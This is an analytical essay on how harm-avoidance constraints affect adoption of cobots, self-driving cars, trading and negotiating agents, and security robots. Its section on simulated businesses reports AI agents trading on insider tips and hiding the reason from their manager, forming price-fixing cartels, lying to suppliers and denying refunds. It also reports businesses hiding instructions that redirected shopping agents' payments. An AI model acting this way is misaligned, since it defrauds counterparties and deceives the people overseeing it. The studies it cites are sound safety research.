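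Cobots are a partial counterexample to Sawyer's claim that businesses do not adopt fundamental safeguards voluntarily. Robot makers and employers had the chance to help draft ISO 10218-2, and accident insurers paid for the pain research. But the law already required some protection around industrial robots, so buyers who did not choose cobots would usually have needed a fence. Firms that bought cobots for shared work replaced one safeguard with another that suited them better. The contact limits opened a market by allowing robots to work without a fence, but largely confined that market to light, slow work. Svarny and colleagues name reduced speed and limited payload as the main obstacles to wider industrial use.

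A company can buy a robot with force and speed limits and still not keep to them. The installer sets a cobot's maximum speed and force, measures the impacts and lowers the settings until the results are acceptable. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) notes that many installations exceed the limits because their safety parameters were set wrongly. Most of these errors may be accidental, but a manager under pressure to speed up a line would have a reason to exceed the limits deliberately.

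### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots fit awkwardly into these rules. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public and excludes service robots, consumer products, police work and military use. A humanoid in a warehouse may be closer to that scope than one in a home, but none of the standard's clause headings deals with robots that have to keep their balance. An arm bolted to a table is usually safest stopped with its power off, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on someone.

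The contact limits would also make a humanoid slow. If half the mass of a 60 kg robot counts, as it would for an arm, the formula allows the robot to walk into someone's chest at no more than 0.43 m/s, about a quarter of the walking speed the standard assumes for people. The limit falls to 0.36 m/s if the whole mass counts, which is arguably more appropriate for a robot that moves its whole body. A humanoid that walks as fast as the people around it would therefore have to detect them and slow down in time. Google DeepMind's new model can already halt a humanoid when a person comes near, but a factory that wanted to use it instead of a light curtain would need evidence that it is as reliable.

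## Cautious driving rules and the sale of self-driving cars

Caution makes a factory robot somewhat less productive. A harm-avoidance rule could similarly put off buyers of self-driving cars by making the cars slow, but it could also deter them in two other ways. Other people could take advantage of the car's caution and push in front of it, and the car would give its owner's safety no priority, so it might sacrifice the owner's life to save others.

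### The distance to the car in front

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that a self-driving car cannot be required to avoid every accident. A car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid being surrounded is to stay parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead requires that the car never cause an accident and that it leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. They developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

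RSS has five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, it must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

- *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
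- *ρ* is the rear car's response time, the delay before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- *b* is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

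Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate the minimum safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 0.3 g in that time, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With good brakes and grip, it then slows at 0.6 g or more, while the front car slows at up to 1 g. The rear car could therefore travel 12.9 m before braking and 59.5 m while braking, and the front car could stop in 31.9 m, so the gap must be at least 40.5 m.

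Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, used camera recordings from 98 American cars and found an average following gap of 1.42 seconds on highways, or 35.5 m at 25 m/s. The middle half of drivers kept between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds, or 30 to 40 m. An RSS car would therefore leave slightly more room than about three-quarters of these drivers.

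Following at the RSS distance costs the buyer almost no time. The car travels as fast as the one ahead, but stays 5 m further back than it would with an average human gap, so it arrives 0.2 seconds later. The longer gap mainly reduces the road's capacity. If every car were 5 m long and followed at the RSS distance, a lane would carry about 1,980 cars an hour instead of 2,220, or 11% fewer. Other drivers may also move into the longer gap, but each one delays the car by less than two seconds.

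Obeying the speed limit would make the buyer's trips longer. Huang and colleagues found that highway traffic moved well above the posted limit, especially where the limit was low. If the surrounding traffic did 55 mph on a 45 mph road, a law-abiding car would take 13.3 minutes to cover ten miles, while the other cars would take 10.9.

### Planning for the worst case

The RSS distance is close to the gap human drivers leave only under favourable assumptions about brakes and grip. Koopman and colleagues calculated it for many combinations of braking and grip, all at 25 m/s. The last column of the table below is again based on a 5 m car length.

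| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver, for comparison | 35.5 m | 2,220 |
| Rear car brakes at 0.6 g, front car at 1 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| Rear car at 0.6 g, front car may stop instantly | 72.4 m | 1,160 |
| Rear car at 0.3 g, front car at 1 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| Rear car on ice at 0.05 g, front car at 1 g | 695.3 m | 130 |

A car that kept the icy-road distance all year would avoid most rear-end collisions but would be useless on a busy road. Koopman and colleagues conclude that a single worst-case rule is unlikely to produce a vehicle that people want to use. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for their research and employed one of them, Weast, so this admission comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

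One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry, level motorway or patchy ice on a hill, and calculate a safe distance for each. The car switches sets as conditions change. Its distance is then provably safe if it has identified the conditions correctly, but it may misidentify them. The same method applies to parked cars. A child might run out from behind any of them, but a car that always drove as if one would could cause permanent gridlock. The car therefore slows down more when a ball rolls into the road than it does at midnight, when a child is less likely to appear.

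Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their model, *RSS*, to be useful as well as consistent with the law and easy to verify. They expected overly defensive cars to confuse other drivers and block traffic, which would limit their deployment. They rejected a rule that would let a car change lanes only where nobody else had to adjust. In heavy traffic, that rule would recreate the freezing robot problem. Even so, *RSS* has a reputation for excessive caution. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) calls it overly conservative and tests a shorter safety distance on traffic recorded on Shanghai's freeways.

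Mobileye presents the constraint as a selling point. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, it claims that public acceptance of self-driving cars depends primarily on developers' ability to measure risk and ensure safety. Mobileye has an obvious interest in that claim, but the argument is plausible because the gap that Koopman and colleagues calculated for good conditions inconveniences the buyer very little.

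### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

A careful car loses more time if other people start to rely on its care. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who gives way at a crosswalk. The pedestrian and the driver play a game of chicken, in which each wants to go first but both do worst if neither gives way. In the illustrative payoffs below, the pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell, and a delay lowers either side's payoff by 1.

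| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −1 | −100, −20 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

Suppose the car keeps going with probability *p*, and the pedestrian counts waiting as a loss of 1 and being hit as a loss of 100. Stepping out then has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the pedestrian does better by stepping out only if *p* is below 1%. With human drivers, some of whom are drunk, distracted or in a hurry, *p* may well be higher, in which case the pedestrian waits. If the car always yields, *p* is zero, so the pedestrian steps out every time and the car has to wait.

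Pedestrians stepping out in front of a cautious self-driving car would slow its journey through a city considerably. At 40 km/h, a car covers a kilometre in 90 seconds. If ten people step out along the way and each delays it by 6 seconds, the trip takes 150 seconds and the average speed drops to 24 km/h. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050 for this reason. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he taught, he expected this disadvantage to hamper adoption, but he also thought it might lead cities towards neighbourhoods built around walking.

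The owner loses this time because other people know about the rule. If pedestrians believed the car might not yield, it would rarely have to stop, even if it yielded just as reliably. Pedestrians already have that doubt about human drivers, but a manufacturer could hardly create it by programming a car to hit pedestrians one time in a hundred. Clarke's intruder exploits a rule in the same way, by ordering a robot guard to wait and so disabling it. Other drivers could also exploit the car's rule by taking the right of way, since the car would always give it up.

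Pedestrians also have to recognise the car as automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that automated cars will arrive gradually, so people may not know whether a computer or a human is driving. If pedestrians cannot tell the cars apart, automated cars always yield, and human drivers fail to yield 5% of the time, the overall risk that a car will not yield drops below 1% only when more than 80% of cars are automated. This uncertainty protects today's robotaxis less, because their roof sensors make them easy to spot.

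Fines could deter pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars without making the cars dangerous. If one crossing in ten led to a fine as bad as 20 delays, stepping out would be as bad as two delays on average, while waiting would mean only one. The cars' cameras could supply the evidence, although a city might prefer slower cars to fining pedestrians.

Millard-Ball's prediction comes from a model rather than street observations, and the growth of robotaxis barely tests it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries many robotaxi passengers in San Francisco, so pedestrians have not made its cars unusable there. But its national fleet was only about 3,000 cars in late 2025, far too few to cause the gridlock he describes. A better test would compare how long robotaxis and human-driven taxis wait at the same crossings, and track whether the difference grows as residents get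 used to the robotaxis.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

A harm-avoidance rule that counts everyone equally could require a car to kill its own passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans on this question. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

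Participants were much less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers at all costs. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying each car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for the car that minimised deaths and 50 for the one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for participants' own cars.

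Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone benefits if others buy the self-sacrificing car but prefers to ride in a different one. A law could require the same algorithm in every car, but participants disliked that too. In the sixth survey, participants' median rating of their likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. These ratings are points on a scale, not percentages of people, so they do not show how many Americans would buy a car or how far demand would fall.

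Regulation might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose that self-driving cars would save 30,000 lives a year, and that a sacrifice rule would save 30 more each year. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, 30,000 more people would die, and the rule would take 1,000 years to save that many.

Such small numbers are realistic, because a car seldom faces a certain choice between its passenger and a crowd. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that these cases are unlikely, but expect buyers to give them too much weight because they are emotionally powerful. The surveys are also weak evidence about sales. Participants were paid 25 cents each, saw no price and had never ridden in a self-driving car, and the question drew their attention to the one situation in which it would kill them. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that surveys of this kind may not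 reflect the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion on a very new issue and may not last.

RSS mostly avoids the dilemma because it requires a car to avoid an accident only if the car can do so without causing another. It would not generally require a swerve into a wall. Robotaxi passengers also do not buy the car or choose its algorithm. The company that owns the car may have to pay for injuries both inside and outside it, so it has less reason than a private owner to favour passengers, although it would lose customers if they thought the car might sacrifice them.

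### Waymo's growth and crash record

Waymo now provides most of the evidence on how the public responds to cautious cars. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports that the company reached 13 metropolitan areas when it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. The four million trips in the title are an estimate, because Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses firmer figures from the state regulator and reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day and the most in any month so far.

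El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter and concludes from the company's latest figures that its advantage has not declined with scale. The figures come from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in them.

Comparing fatal crash rates requires a great many miles of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles at 30 mph. At that rate, human drivers would have one or two fatal accidents over the distance Waymo drives in a quarter, and six or seven over the distance it drives in a year. A large difference from human drivers could therefore show up in a year's record but not in a quarter's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand a thousandfold improvement, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate,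 or 150 years at Waymo's present rate. They add that any change to the planning software would restart the count of miles.

Comparisons of injury rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers depend on the roads used, since empty streets are easy to drive on, and on the number of people on board. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Waymo would therefore have somewhat fewer injuries per mile even if its cars drove no better than people do.

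Press reports from 2025 onwards have described Waymo's cars as more assertive than before. If they are right, the company has done what Koopman and colleagues recommended and given up some caution in ordinary conditions to make its cars more useful. Crash rates on the same streets before and after the change would show how it affected safety.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, opened an inquiry in October 2025. Waymo changed its software in November, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the whole fleet had the update by the end of that month. In December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 cars, for which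 this update was the fix.

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district in Texas had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. None of the incidents involved a collision. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

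Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes preliminary findings on one violation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

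Remote assistants help keep a cautious car from waiting indefinitely when it is unsure. In this case, a remote assistant overrode the car's correct decision to stop. The fault also fits a broader pattern, since NHTSA describes the defect as cars passing a bus after first slowing or stopping. The human drivers of the five other vehicles broke the same law, though one incident cannot establish whether people or self-driving cars break it more often.

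In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If the improvement lasts, the company will have taken several months to make its cars obey a basic school bus safety rule.

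NHTSA is also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child who had run into the road between vehicles, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the human driver's car would have struck her with more than five times the energy. That comparison relies on Waymo's own model and assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph. A person who saw children arriving at school might have been driving more slowly, and NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those times.

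### Whether caution helped Waymo

Excessive caution has also caused trouble for Waymo. Lung and Carlson report that when a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. A human driver would have treated the unlit signals as stop signs and carried on.

Still, the school districts asked for restrictions, and federal agencies opened investigations, because the cars had not been cautious enough. That suggests caution protects Waymo's access to the streets, which it needs to sell rides. The evidence is lopsided, however, because investigators look into cars that fail to stop for school buses, but not cars that hesitate at junctions and lose passengers to other taxis. Neither problem has stopped Waymo from expanding, and it opened in three more cities during the investigations.

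Slow driving also doesn't seem to be Waymo's main commercial difficulty. Its cars drive nearly half their Californian miles empty, which is a far greater burden than keeping an extra 5 m behind the car in front. Caution probably helped Waymo more than it hurt, at least while robotaxis remain a small part of the traffic and pedestrians have had little time to learn how to exploit them.

Waymo's success is weaker evidence of how private buyers would respond. The company operates the cars itself and can spread the cost of remote assistants and software fixes over millions of rides. A household that bought a self-driving car would face its delays every day, and would have more reason than an occasional passenger to look for a setting that made it less cautious.

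## Software agents in brokerage and trading

A software agent that bargains for a client can cost the counterparty money by doing its job well, because a better price for one side usually comes at the other's expense. A self-driving car, by contrast, hurts people only when something goes wrong.

### A bargain between 80 and 120

Suppose the owner of a used machine will sell for no less than 80, and a buyer will pay no more than 120. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 80 and the buyer gains 120 − *p*. The gains always add up to 40, so anything one side wins by haggling comes from the other.

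If a seller will accept as little as 80 and a buyer will pay up to 120, a seller's agent that charges 110 leaves the buyer 10 better off than with no deal but 30 worse off than at a price of 80. Whether the agent has harmed the buyer depends on which of these is the comparison. If missing out on a better price counts as harm, any price above 80 harms the buyer and any price below 120 harms the seller, so an agent forbidden to harm anyone cannot agree to any price. Refusing to trade would break Asimov's rule against allowing harm through inaction, because both sides would lose their share of the 40 gain from trade.

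The seller might hire one of three agents. The first has no restrictions, so it invents a rival offer of 115 and sells at that price. The second is not allowed to lie, but it can keep the floor of 80 secret, point to real sales of similar machines and turn down low offers, and it might sell for 105. The third must weigh both sides' gains equally. The two gains add up to 40 at every price, so it has no reason to hold out for a higher one, and a buyer who bargains hard will get the machine for 80.

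A designer could tell the even-handed agent to split the gain equally, which would set the price at 100 if the agent knew the seller's minimum of 80 and the buyer's maximum of 120. But a buyer who knew about the rule could claim a maximum of 90 and pay 85. Giving the buyer's gain a smaller weight than the seller's doesn't help. With a weight *w*, the agent maximises (*p* − 80) + *w*(120 − *p*), which rises with the price *p* as long as *w* is below 1. The agent would therefore push for 120, the same price it would seek if it gave the buyer's gain no weight.

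| Seller's agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, lies about a rival offer | 115 | 35 | 5 |
| May not lie | 105 | 25 | 15 |
| Splits the gain, buyer is honest | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Splits the gain, buyer claims a ceiling of 90 | 85 | 5 | 35 |
| Weighs both sides equally, buyer bargains hard | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Hardly any seller would hire an even-handed agent, although both sides might share the cost of one as a mediator. The choice between the liar and the honest agent is closer. If a buyer who sees through the lie walks away, the liar earns more on average than the honest agent only when buyers believe the lie more than 71% of the time (25/35). At 80%, the liar averages 28 and the honest agent 25. If buyers who have not caught the agent lying return for a second machine, on which either agent would honestly earn 25, the liar averages 48 in total (28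 plus 80% of 25) and the honest agent earns 50. A client selling once to a stranger may prefer the liar, but a firm that deals with the same people every week probably would not.

### Which harms the law forbids

The law treats an ordinary loss differently from a loss by deceit. A broker's main duty is to the client. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, and both American and EU rules require them to seek the best terms when they carry out a client's order. Brokers have no duty to get the counterparty a good price, and doing so at the client's expense would be disloyal. A software agent that weighed both sides equally could therefore hardly do a broker's job lawfully.

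The counterparty has a right to honest dealing. Securities law forbids fraud, insider trading and market manipulation, such as placing fake orders to move a price. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. Bargaining is more of a grey area. American law generally tolerates a seller's agent who falsely claims that the client won't go below 110, because buyers expect such bluffs. Inventing a rival offer of 115 is riskier, since it is a false statement of fact that the buyer may rely on.

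Human brokers have therefore long worked under a conditional constraint, which allows them to cause ordinary losses but not to deceive, manipulate or collude. Software that could not ask for more than 80 would be useless to a seller, but a ban on inventing rival offers would only hold the software to the standard that already applies to human brokers.

### Controls on automated trading

Trading firms also run their software under a different kind of constraint, which limits errors. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them.

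MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has imposed similar duties on algorithmic traders since 2018. Firms must test their algorithms, limit the price, value and size of orders, and keep a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges have their own safeguards, called circuit breakers. American exchanges generally pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%.

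Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, showed in 2012 what can happen without adequate controls. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
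3. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on. Power Peg started up and, without its counter, never stopped buying and selling.

In about 45 minutes, a server at Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could stop orders.

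Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, under 3% of what it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The risk of such a loss was a far stronger reason than the fine to install proper controls. The firm already had an automatic shut-off for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router that sent customers' orders to market. This somewhat supports Sawyer's view that businesses neglect safeguards unless somebody makes them act, even when the business itself is the most likely victim.

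The market access rule is meant to protect other market participants as well as the broker, but only from errors and failures like Knight's, which gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. These controls are therefore not harm-avoidance constraints in the usual sense. An order to buy a pensioner's shares the day before the firm expects them to rise 10% would pass every check, as long as the firm could afford it and had no inside information. Trading firms can accept such rules because the rules mainly stop them from losing money by mistake.

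### Agents that shop and negotiate

Language models can now handle both the conversation in a deal and the order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities. A purchase that included all of them was worth twice the average price, and one that missed any was worth nothing. The customer's score was this value minus the price paid. For a meal with an average price of $20, a customer who paid $18 would score 22 if the meal was suitable and −18 if it was not.

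When the shopping agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. Agents often did worse with more options. Going from three search results to a hundred cut the total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all the agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, even though later proposals might have been better. A client could lose far more through such careless choices than through a ban on lying.

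The same simulation tested whether deceit is profitable. Some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others hid instructions to the shopping agent in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were more susceptible, and the hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. In the bargaining example, lying is no longer profitable once buyers believe the lie less than 71% of the time. Businesses may therefore have less reason to want a dishonest agent as more customers use agents that are hard to fool.

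However, honesty would not protect a client with a weak agent from ordinary losses. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated deals between consumers' and sellers' agents and concluded that users of less capable agents could lose significant sums when dealing with stronger ones. A client who can afford only one improvement might do better to pay for a more capable agent than for one willing to lie.

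Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for an ideal negotiator. This delay reduced the possible gains by 21% to 34%, or 8 to 14 of the 40 in the bargaining example. The level of patience set in an agent's prompt affected the division of the gains more than anything else in the experiment. The client can change that setting freely and lawfully, although the best choice depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

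### Lying and price-fixing in simulated businesses

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran an early test of a trading agent's honesty by putting GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. While under pressure to improve its results, the model received an insider tip about a coming merger and could not legally trade on it. It usually did so anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models also cheat in simulations that reward profit.

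Much of the recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers by email and handles customer complaints. In an "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena. When playing alone, Claude averaged just over $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These results seemed to suggest that ruthless agents make more money.

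Anthropic's next models make that less clear. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying seen in Opus 4.7 and less price-fixing, but much lower profits. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and honesty may explain some of that gap. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its vending machine mostly empty, and overpriced its Coke. When the testers reduced its reasoning, it did much better, probably because it forgot less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Much of the shortfall therefore had little to do with honesty.

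Claude Fable 5 resumed lying but still performed poorly. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper competitor. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

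The arena games offer a more direct comparison of clean and dirty tactics:

| Reported in 2026 | Finished ahead | Finished behind |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, with clean tactics | Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| June | GPT-5.5, which never agreed to fix prices | Claude Fable 5, which started every price-fixing scheme |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid $655 in refunds | Claude Opus 5, which paid $8.54 in refunds |
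| September | GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it had not paid for | Claude Opus 5.5, which gave suppliers fake price histories |

The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praising his own company's model. The August figures are in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals. If GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds covered six games, as Opus 5's did, treating customers fairly cost it about $109 a game, or roughly 1% of the $9,619 it averages when playing alone.

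In three of these four comparisons, the model with the cleaner record finished ahead. But all the winners were OpenAI models and all the losers were Anthropic models, so the pattern may only reflect which company's models are better at running a shop. The September games also weaken the pattern. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol still averaged $14,428 when playing alone, second only to GPT-6 Astra.

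A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction not to lie and compare the profits. Such instructions can change behaviour, at least for coercion. TechRepublic describes a separate benchmark in which a clear rule against coercion reduced the worst conduct of every model tested.

Cheating is also unusually safe in the simulation. Complaints to management in the August games received the same automatic reply and had no effect, whereas a real supplier might refuse further business and a real cartel might be prosecuted. Models also often detect that nobody is being harmed. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 rejected a dishonest plan, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent deterred by consequences might behave better in a real market, where cheating could be punished, but its client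 could rely on it only where a lie was likely to be discovered.

### Delegating trades in 2026

Regulators still deal mainly with the firm that uses an agent. The market access rule covers a broker's own orders and those that customers direct themselves through its connection. Neither this rule nor MiFID II requires a person to approve each trade. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to language models as they do to other technology. A broker can therefore let an agent trade alone, but remains responsible for what it does.

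Payment companies are also preparing for agents. Bansal and colleagues note that Google worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, on a protocol that uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for purchases by agents. A mandate records what the user has authorised, which protects clients from their own agents. Such a limit should be easy to sell, because the buyer benefits from it. Bansal and colleagues also recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, because agents in their market made mistakes that lost clients money.

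None of the experiments let a real client choose between an honest agent and a dishonest one, so they cannot show that anyone has lost business by being honest. A regulated broker would probably lose little. The broker could not lawfully have promised the extra 10 that the liar earned in the bargaining example, and a client who discovered the lie might suspect the agent of others. Private sellers have a stronger temptation to lie, because a false claim about a rival offer for a used car rarely reaches court and someone who sells one car every ten years has little reputation to lose.

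## Security and police robots

Guards and police officers sometimes have to restrain or hurt people, so a robot that is not allowed to harm anyone could be unable to do part of their job. A software agent, by contrast, can do a broker's job without touching anyone.

### A guard under the First Law

The First Law protects attackers as well as victims. Suppose a thief grabbing a woman's bag will probably bruise her arm, and she picks up a bottle that could fracture his skull. A robot that compares only the injuries would hold her back, because a fracture is worse than a bruise. Clarke, who raised this problem, adds that the law makes no provision even for a single terrorist who threatens many lives, although some of Asimov's stories let a robot hurt one person to save a greater number. Robots that obey the law would also be of limited use in prisons and nurseries, where staff have to discipline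 people.

An intruder could also disable the guard with an order to wait. A robot told to do nothing until it hears its name might take the order literally and suspend most of its functions. Clarke notes that Asimov never explored whether the First Law still works in that state. If it doesn't, the robot would not protect anyone the intruder attacked.

The wait order is easy to deal with, because an owner can have the robot take orders only from authorised staff. It is much harder to build a robot that can tell who started a fight and how much force would be fair.

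### Robots that watch

Companies that sell guard robots have mostly avoided this difficulty by selling robots that can't use force. The best-known is Knightscope, a Californian company whose K5 robot patrols car parks and shopping centres at walking pace. It can record faces and number plates, play warnings and connect a passer-by to a guard, but it can't climb stairs or hold anyone. According to edgar.tools' *Knightscope, Inc*, the company also sells a monitoring service with a "human in the loop". When the robot detects an intruder, a guard or police officer decides whether to use force.

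In September 2023, New York leased a K5 security robot for the Times Square subway station at about $9 an hour, half the median American guard's wage of about $18. At those rates, covering one post around the clock for a year would cost about $79,000 with the robot and $158,000 in wages with human guards. But police officers accompanied the K5 on its early patrols, so the city was paying for both the robot and the officers. It withdrew the robot from the station in early 2024.

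The price may also be too low to last. Knightscope reported a gross loss of $4.8 million for 2025. Quartr's *Knightscope (KSCP) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists revenue of $11.3 million, so the company spent about $1.42 to deliver each dollar's worth of products and services. If that ratio held for the robots alone, an hour priced at $9 would cost nearly $13 to provide.

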